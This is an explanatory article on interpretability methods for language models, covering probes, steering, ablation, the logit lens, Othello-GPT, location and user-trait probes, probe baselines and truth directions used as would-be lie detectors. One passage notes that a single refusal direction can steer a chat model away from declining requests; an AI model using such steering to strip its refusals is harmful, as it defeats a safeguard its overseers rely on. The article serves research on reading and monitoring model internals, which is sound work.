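# Locating and interpreting internal representations of abstract concepts in language models

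## What an internal representation is and what counts as finding one

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next in a passage. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the computation again. To compute these probabilities, the model first computes many thousands of intermediate numbers for every word in the passage. An internal representation of a concept is a pattern in those intermediate numbers that goes with the concept. For ambition, it would be a regular difference between the numbers the model computes when a text implies that a person is ambitious and the numbers it computes when the text does not.

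Developers choose the architecture and the training text, but these patterns form as an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numerical settings to improve the model's predictions. Interpretability is the field that looks for them. The interest is partly scientific and partly practical, since a reliable internal sign that a model treats a statement as false, or a conversation as a test, would be more useful than the model's own report. Finding a pattern that correlates with a concept is fairly easy, but it is much harder to show that the pattern represents the concept and not something that often accompanies it. For example, a prompt that tells a model to answer as a lawyer also brings in legal vocabulary, a formal tone and different topics, any of which can change the model's internal values.

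### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a fixed list of numbers, called the token's embedding. In Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta that many of the experiments use, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. At this stage, "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

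The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that "river" a few words earlier can alter the numbers at "bank". The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate: whatever one layer adds remains available to every later layer, unless some layer cancels it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the total after layer ℓ is

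h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ,

where h(0) is the embedding. The list h(ℓ) at a given token is the activation at that layer and token. After the last layer the model compares the activation with one stored list for each token in its vocabulary, a step called unembedding, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

In these models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the activation at the last token can reflect the whole passage, and many studies read the model there. Researchers look for concepts in directions, which may span all 4,096 entries of the residual stream, rather than in single entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of activations, adjust the layers to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect entry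 number 2,017, for example, to mean anything by itself.

### What makes a concept abstract

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. This definition covers the colour blue, which a short list of words can identify, as well as ambition, which has no such list. A reader infers ambition from the situation, such as when someone asks for a harder assignment or practises the piano until midnight. Here, a concept is abstract when it has no fixed wording and the reader has to infer it from context.

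This makes good examples hard to write. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of texts meant to differ only in one abstract concept. A language model took sentences from old novels as templates and wrote two versions of each, one with the concept and one without, keeping the sentence structure. For ambition, the version with the concept reads "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently, and the version without it reads "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty. The two match well in structure but not quite in wording, since "aim" and "million" suggest ambition even outside the sentence.

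### The linear representation hypothesis

Most methods for finding concepts assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, moving an activation along the direction strengthens the concept, moving it back weakens it, and the activation's position along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The idea goes back to word embeddings of the early 2010s, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly equal to the step from "man" to "woman". That example is famous but not very typical. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on tests of such analogies but below 30% on a larger test.

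The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a model uses has a direction, is already false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot represent, because a line from Monday to Sunday would put those neighbouring days at opposite ends. Other researchers have found numbers arranged in a spiral. The weak version holds only that some concepts have directions. Lee and colleagues argue that no counterexample can refute it, because its defender can always reply that the hypothesis was not meant to cover that concept.

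Their remedy is to make the claim about a specific model, place in the model, concept and set of texts, with a stated tolerance for error. The concept is linearly represented there if some weights W and offset b exist such that the prediction W·h + b has an average error within the tolerance, so the claim can be false. For example, suppose the concept is ambition, the model is Llama-3-8B, the texts are the sentence pairs just described and the tolerance is 10%. Abdelwahab and colleagues' linear predictor was right for 91% of the test sentences at layer 15 and 81% at layer 1, so the claim holds at layer 15 but fails at layer 1 unless someone finds better weights.

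Evidence that a model represents one concept linearly in one layer gives little support for the same claim about another concept or layer. Lee and colleagues note that the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to a model's final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and there is no settled explanation for this difference. Results also vary by concept. In two models, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but none between companies and their chief executives, apparently because the company and executive pairs occur together less often in the training text. Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

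### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations had two entries instead of 4,096, and the concept is that the speaker is a lawyer. A researcher runs the model on many texts with a lawyer speaking and finds an average activation of (3, 1). For matched texts without a lawyer, the average is (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference of means, (2, 0). This is the simplest way to obtain a concept direction. Dividing (2, 0) by its length, 2, gives the unit direction (1, 0).

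A new text produces the activation (2.5, 4). Its projection onto the direction, meaning its position along that direction, is 2.5. This is above 2, the midpoint between the two groups, so the text counts as having a lawyer in it. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs; steering by 2 moves the activation to (4.5, 4). To ablate the concept, the researcher subtracts the activation's entire component along the direction, which leaves (0, 4). The same steps work in any number of dimensions. In the formulas, m₁ and m₀ are the averages with and without the concept, h is an activation, α is the strength of steering, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

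| Operation | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | d = m₁ − m₀ | (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0) |
| Unit direction | u = d / length of d | (2, 0) / 2 = (1, 0) |
| Projection | p = u · h | 1 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 2.5 |
| Midpoint | t = u · (m₁ + m₀) / 2 | (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 |
| Steering | h′ = h + αu | (2.5, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (4.5, 4) |
| Ablation | h′ = h − (u · h)u | (2.5, 4) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 4) |

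Ablation sets the first entry to 0, but its average in texts without a lawyer is 1. The edited activation is therefore unusual even for texts without a lawyer, and the model may rarely produce one like it. Any odd behaviour after the edit may not be caused by the loss of the concept.

The example also worked because both groups of texts had the same average, 1, in the second entry. Suppose this entry tracks legal vocabulary, and the researcher had chosen the texts less carefully, so that the lawyer texts averaged (3, 3) and the others (1, 1). The unit direction would then be about (0.71, 0.71), with a midpoint of about 2.8. A newspaper report of a trial, with many legal terms but no lawyer speaking, might have the activation (1, 4). It would score 3.5 on this direction and be wrongly classified as a lawyer speaking, whereas it would score 1 on the original direction and be classified correctly.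 The error can't be seen in the arithmetic, and testing on more texts collected in the same careless way wouldn't expose it, because the bad direction would score very well on them.

### Four families of method

A probe is a simple predictor trained to recover a property from activations. The researcher labels a set of texts, records the activations h, fits weights w and an offset b so that w · h + b separates the labels, and tests the result on held-out texts. Difference of means gives an especially simple probe. A fitted probe has more freedom and will use any clue that helps, including the identity of particular words. To correct for this, researchers train a second probe on a control task in which every word has an arbitrary label, so that memorising words is the only way to succeed. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and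 colleagues (2026) measure what a probe can decode by its selectivity, which is the real score minus the control score. Abdelwahab and colleagues instead shuffled the training labels and scored the probe against the true labels. Its score fell to about 50%, but it would have done so whatever the activations contained, so this check rules out very little.

Researchers intervene on a model by changing its activations during a run and recording what happens to the output. Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to change the output, while ablation tests whether the model needs that direction. A third kind of intervention, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. Any large enough change to the activations may disturb a model, so a serious experiment includes a change of equal size in a random direction. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical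 Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tried to change the category to which a model assigned people, places and other things. Their directions succeeded in 56% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1% for random directions. Even a clear success does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where one direction can steer a chat model towards or away from declining a request, but other structures, so far unidentified, may also represent the concept.

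A direction that is good for reading a concept may not be equally good for steering. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why the two are different objects even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Halving the unit used for the first entry of every activation doubles that entry's values. The steering step (2, 0) then becomes (4, 0), but a probe's weight on that entry has to halve to keep the probe's score the same. Yao and colleagues also find a related slip in the well-known study behind the refusal result. Its steering used the full difference of means, so the length of that vector affected the outcome, while its ablation used only the vector's orientation. The study presented both as evidence for the same direction.

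Feature dictionaries, unlike probes and difference of means, do not require researchers to choose a concept in advance. The usual tool for building one is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a feature is active and try to identify what it represents. The dictionary can have far more entries than the activation has numbers because a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows theoretically that even if a model must both store its features along directions and read them off linearly, the number it can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

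The logit lens turns activations into words. A transformer applies its unembedding only after the last layer, but a researcher can apply it to h(ℓ) at any layer ℓ and list the highest-scoring tokens. The same method works on a concept direction. Suppose that in the two-dimensional model the stored list for "court" is (2, 0) and the list for "apple" is (0, 2). Steering by 1 along (1, 0) would then raise the score of "court" by 2 and leave the score of "apple" unchanged. A direction for being a lawyer passes a quick check if it favours "court", "counsel" and "plaintiff", but a direction that represents only legal vocabulary would produce the same list.

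The lens works poorly for some models and layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gave no plausible predictions for some models, and that the same feature may take a different form at different layers. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which adds a small learned correction for each layer. In a later test in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding accuracy in the middle layers was between 0.05 and 0.08 with the plain lens and between 0.30 and 0.36 with a learned one. Abstract concepts tend to be clearest in the middle layers, so the plain lens is weakest where it would be most useful. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these tools for non-experts, cautions that a word ranked first at layer 10 may be gone by the final layer, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top word.

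### Four questions to put to every case

A claim to have found a concept inside a model can mean several things, and four questions distinguish them. First, can a simple predictor recover the concept from the model's activations on texts the predictor has not seen? Second, could the same predictor do as well from the words alone? Third, does the predictor still work when the topic, format or wording changes? Fourth, does the model use the representation, so that changing it changes the output in the way the concept would lead one to expect?

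A probe can read ambition from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B with about 91% accuracy, but it is unclear whether it detects more than the words in the text. Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained a probe on the average of each example's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that tokens have before any layer runs, and it reached 87%. Word meanings without order or context were therefore nearly as good as the model's own processing. They see more sign of inference in longer texts. In their 32-sentence stories, only two sentences imply ambition, and the probe's output at the latest word rose and fell with those sentences, while a running average over the whole story did not. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because two sentences have little effect on an average of 32, whatever is being averaged. An average over the current sentence alone would have been a fairer comparison.

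A much smaller model shows how the later answers can differ from one another. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket has to match the latest one still open. Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point. A probe could read depth from the model, with estimates that correlated with the true values at 0.67 in the harder versions of the task. The reading reflects more than the individual token, because the same bracket can occur at any depth, depending on the string before it. It generalized only partly to strings longer or more deeply nested than those in training. The probe still tended to rank depths in the right order, but its values were worse than a constant guess at the average. When the researchers ablated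 the depth direction, the model matched brackets as well as before.

The model needed a single attention link, from each closing bracket to its partner. Cutting that link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a link chosen at random. However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation instead of on the residual stream, the depth and distance directions did appear to help determine where the link should go. An ablation without effect therefore shows only that the model did not need a direction at the place where the researchers removed it, and removing it elsewhere may have an effect.

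The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses also appears outside toy models. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model from Google, and split the activations into dictionary features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how much they affected the model's output. The two rankings shared about 12% of their features. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The probe's weights did not distinguish the first two groups, so ablation was needed to tell them apart.

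## Board positions, places and user traits: what a probe shows beyond the text

In the bracket-matching transformers, researchers looked for a small, exactly known state, the number of open brackets. A better-known experiment did the same with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows where every disc went and who placed it, but finding a disc's present colour means working through all the later flips.

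Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square, and the training data didn't include the rules or the board. On new games its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without the games that begin with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

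The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe was wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than its 27% error rate on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues took a position from a game, chose one disc, and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe classified that disc as the other colour. They repeated the adjustment at every later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information from before the edit. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N highest-ranked moves and counted the mismatches. The edit reduced the average number of mismatches from 2.68 to 0.12. On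 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have supplied the right moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that the model computes its moves from something like a board.

The linear probe failed because of how the squares were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. Suppose the activations have a direction on which that player's discs are at +1 and the opponent's at −1. A black disc is then at +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no fixed weight on this direction can pick out black discs. A nonlinear probe can, by combining the direction with whose turn it is. With the new labels, the best linear accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.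 Plain steering along the probe's directions also changed the model's moves as intended, cutting the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seem the natural categories to a person, but the model didn't need to use them. A probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board does, so the model probably has another way to find moves besides using the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the basic result beyond one small network in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Llama-2, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features.

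### From a game to places and people

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, represents where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounts for; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For the largest model, R² on held-out places was 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. A nonlinear probe scored only slightly higher on the world and lower on New York City.

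Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the map could be in the probe and not in the model. If the model had only a separate feature for each country, a probe could learn from its training labels where each country lies and put every town at the centre of its country. To test this, they trained probes with one whole country left out. For each target place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position was. Chance is 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing from the training data. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence for a real map. For a missing borough of New York, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to guessing. Putting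 ten random tokens in front of a name also lowered the probes' scores more than they had expected.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested whether Llama-2-Chat-13B represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, aiming to display these traits next to the conversation. Real conversations with such labels were hard to find, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate thousands of them. The prompt for a male user included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." After each conversation they appended a sentence beginning "I think the gender of this user is" and trained a linear probe on the last token. The best accuracies were between 94% and 98%.

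They also trained a second set of probes, at the end of the user's last message, and used these for steering. For each trait they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and steered the model towards opposite values of the trait. GPT-4, asked to match the responses to the values, was right in 93% to 100% of cases. Some effects were unexpected. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested direct and connecting flights, but after steering towards low socioeconomic status it said there were no direct flights.

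### When the probe does the work

A probe can score well on a concept that the model does not represent, either because the probe learns the task from its own training data or because the text reveals the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. Their control task gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn these assignments only by memorising them.

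A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer raised the scores to 97.3% and 92.8%, which reduced selectivity to 4.5 points. The larger probe's high score on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because it does almost as well on the control task. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better real scores than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe was relying on it.

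*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for bearing little resemblance to language. "Love", for example, is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but it has a single label in the control task, so the best way to solve the task is to memorise each word's label. Later work has adapted control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1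 8B.

None of this helps much when the text itself reveals the answer. Suppose someone assigned a random gender label to each of Chen and colleagues' invented conversations. No probe could predict the labels of new conversations better than chance, so the control score would be about 50% and the gender probe's selectivity would be high, at 44 points. But a simple classifier based on word counts might predict the real labels as well as the probe.

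Chen and colleagues argued that the probe was not simply picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally increased from layer to layer. But the probe reads the last token of a sentence that is the same in every conversation. That token's activation is identical in all of them before the first layer, and information about the user can only reach it later, through attention. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if attention carried over only word counts.

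### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that ordinary predictors reach from a simple description of the input, such as counts of short runs of letters and words, without any use of the language model. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

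U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is 1 when the probe recovers everything the simple description misses, and 0 when it does no better than the description. The ambition probe from Abdelwahab and colleagues scores 91%, against 87% for averaged token embeddings, so its U is about 0.31 if the ceiling is 100%.

The ceiling matters because a probe's score can fall when the data become less informative, even if the representation is no worse. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies, a task for which the ceiling and floor can be calculated exactly. When the data were changed to reveal less about the quantity of interest, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82.

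For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. Garg's floor came from predictors that received the move number, the square, and whether, when and by which player a disc had gone there, but did not simulate any flips. They were right for 80% of squares. Garg retrained a linear probe for black, white and empty, and it reached 74%, so

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

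The floor is not a minimum, so U can be negative. A negative value only means that the record of who placed each disc predicts the board better than this probe does. The exact figure is not very informative, because Garg's probes had less training data than the originals. Li and colleagues' best linear score, just under 80%, would give a U of about −0.02. The floor also came from nonlinear predictors, which explains part of the gap; with linear ones, U is −0.07. By any of these figures, the linear probe on absolute colours gives no evidence that the model keeps track of flips.

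Garg applied the same measure to the other published probes. The ceiling for these probes is unknown, because nobody can say how well a reader with unlimited knowledge could predict a location from a place name. The values of U are therefore approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only make a positive U too low, while using predictors that are too weak to set the floor makes U too high.

| Probe | Score | Floor | U |
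|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Othello, black/white/empty, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Othello, mine/yours/empty, linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| World places, Llama-2-70B (R²) | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| New York City places, Llama-2-70B (R²) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| User's gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.27 |

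### Which results survive

In the relative encoding, where each Othello square is mine, yours or empty, a linear probe recovers 92% of what the disc flips add. Together with the intervention tests, this makes Othello-GPT the best supported of these cases. The nonlinear probe on absolute colours scores 0.45, probably because Garg's training set was smaller. Li and colleagues' own accuracy of 98.3% would put it at about 0.92 as well.

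The probe for world coordinates also beats a baseline that uses only the spelling of a name, although that baseline reaches a surprisingly high R² of 0.61. Some names contain a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and many others presumably reveal their language. The probe clearly uses information that is not in the spelling, but this doesn't settle whether the model has a map. A model that stored only each town's country would also beat the baseline, because it could supply the country when the name gives no hint of it. Gurnee and Tegmark's test with left-out countries addresses that possibility more directly, and its result was mixed.

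Within New York City, the probes show almost nothing beyond what the spelling of place names gives. Spelling alone gives an R² of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The largest model's R² of 0.36 is inside that interval, and the smallest model's 0.22 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did relatively best on New York, and suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of single cities. An equally plausible explanation is that larger models may make better use of the borough names and numbers in place names.

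The results for truth depend on the training data. Garg re-examined probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained to separate true from false statements in Llama-2. On statements that compare two numbers, wording alone predicts the truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on them shows very little. But probes trained on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while predictions from wording alone were at chance. Probes trained on statements about cities were almost as accurate on negated translations.

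Other probes transferred poorly. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 7% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion one. The wording floor was 0%, because the cues that mark a true statement in one set mark a false one in the other. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned which number was bigger rather than whether the statement was true. The training data for the successful transfers included opposites, either comparisons in both directions or city statements with and without "not", which made that shortcut useless.

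### Why the user-trait result stays open

A predictor that uses only counts of words and letter sequences identifies a user's age with 98% accuracy, gender with 92%, education with 97% and socioeconomic status with 96%. The published probes scored 98%, 94%, 96% and 97%, all within the predictor's margin of error. The predictor's accuracy is nearly the same when it uses only the user's messages instead of the whole conversation. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90%, so part of what it had learned was how GPT-3.5 writes such users.

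Llama-2-Chat may still have a representation of its user, but this experiment can hardly show whether it does. The writing models were instructed to make the trait show in the conversations, and they did. A probe could therefore score about 94% on gender whether Llama-2-Chat inferred the user's gender or merely carried the words forward. Even a perfect probe would beat the gender floor by only eight points. A better experiment would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the trait.

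The floor does not apply to Chen and colleagues' two other pieces of evidence, a user trial and steering results. In the trial, which had 19 participants, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. But all the participants held degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a display that always showed an adult woman with a college education would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming neither of the two oldest participants was over 64. The steering results are stronger evidence because they show that the directions influence the model's answers. However, stereotypes matter for the questions used, and a direction for feminine topics and vocabulary might well produce the same responses as a direction for a female user.

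### How the choice of floor changes the verdict

The same linear probe for black, white and empty gets a U of 0.33 when the floor uses only the move number and the position of the square, 0.24 when the floor also uses the last four moves, and −0.30 when it uses the full record of who placed each disc. Each floor is valid, but for a different question. Comparing the probe with the lowest floor tests whether the activations contain any information about the particular game, while comparing it with the highest tests whether they contain information about the effect of flips. Only the comparison with the highest floor bears on whether the model has worked out the state of the board.

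A floor can also be too high. A program that simulated the flips would predict every square correctly and leave no headroom, and a capable language model given Chen and colleagues' conversations would leave very little. Anything a model computes from the text could also be computed by a strong enough floor, so a floor is useful only if it excludes the computation being tested. That computation is easy to name for Othello, but for a concept such as ambition it is much less clear what counts as wording and what counts as inference. Garg recommends that researchers state the floor before they look at the probe's score, and report a series of increasingly rich floors where no single one is obviously right.

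## Truth: one direction or many

Some truth probes clearly detect more than wording. For example, probes trained on number comparisons could also classify translations. It is less clear what these probes detect, because the true statements in ordinary text are mostly also the ones that the model treats as true and the ones that fit the context, and a probe could be tracking any of these properties. Researchers also disagree about whether a model has one direction for truth or a separate one for each kind of statement.

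### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduce contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for recovering what a model has learned even when its output is wrong and nobody can supply the right answer. CCS therefore uses no labels and relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a question. For each question, they write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and record the activation at the last token of each. The two activations differ because the texts end in different words and because only one of the answers is true. To remove the first difference, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

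A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. CCS looks for the probe that minimizes this loss, averaged over all questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimize it. The second term is small when at least one probability is close to 0. This penalizes uncertain answers, but a probe that always outputs 0 would minimize it. The sum of the two terms is 0.25 for the first probe and 1 for the second, but only 0.0025 for the pair 0.95 and 0.05. The pair 0.05 and 0.95 gives the same loss, so CCS divides the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate.

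CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own output probabilities and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, was given a prefix of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

CCS may not find truth, because other properties also belong to exactly one answer in each pair. If every prompt mentions which answer a certain person prefers, a direction for that preference could reach the same low loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that CCS does not optimize for knowledge and shows in controlled experiments that it can find other features instead. In the same paper, CCS did about as well as unsupervised methods that don't use logical consistency, so its loss may not be why it works.

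### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to labels but used much simpler texts, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They first used activation patching to find where LLaMA-2-13B stores the relevant information. They gave the model a statement that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". Then they copied in activations, one layer and token at a time, from a run in which the city was Toronto. Three groups of activations moved the answer towards TRUE. The group at the city's name probably just identified the city, and the group at the end of the prompt already encoded the answer. They trained their probes on the third group, at the end of the statement.

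The truth probes must be using something other than how likely the text is. Likelihood could explain their results on plain statements about cities, where truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text correlate at 0.85. With "not" in the sentence, however, the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text that stated no facts. Where likelihood and truth conflict, these probes did worse than chance at detecting truth.

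To test whether the model uses these directions, they steered it along each one and measured how much its TRUE and FALSE labels shifted. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, scored 0.33 with the same data and similar accuracy. A fitted probe adjusts its weights to cancel out other features that overlap with truth, which improves classification but moves the probe away from the direction of truth itself.

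The result for the direction for likely text doesn't fit so well. That direction scored 0.70 in the same test, despite being a poor classifier of truth. The test used translations, where truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95, so it is hard to separate their effects. Marks and Tegmark also say that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

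### Why negation reverses a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and an earlier supervised probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. The supervised probe was trained on statements without "not" and failed on statements with it. The tests used only one model, LLaMA 30B, according to the summary *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds that the failure persisted even after some training on other negated sentences. The direction this probe learned therefore does not seem to represent truth.

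Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is universal*, replied that there are two directions. One, g, separates true from false in all sentences. The other, p, does so in affirmative sentences but points the opposite way in negated ones. A plausible candidate for p is association, which Marks and Tegmark had suggested as a confounder: Paris and France go together, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

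t·g + t·s·p.

In affirmative sentences s is always 1, so a probe trained only on those learns g + p. If g and p are perpendicular, its score on a negated sentence is

(g + p) · (t·g − t·p) = t(|g|² − |p|²).

Suppose g is (1, 0) and p is (0, 3). A true negated sentence scores 1 − 9 = −8, and the probe misclassifies every negated sentence, although g alone would classify them all correctly. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences cancels p and leaves g. Bürger and colleagues' proposed classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements.

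Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated statements.

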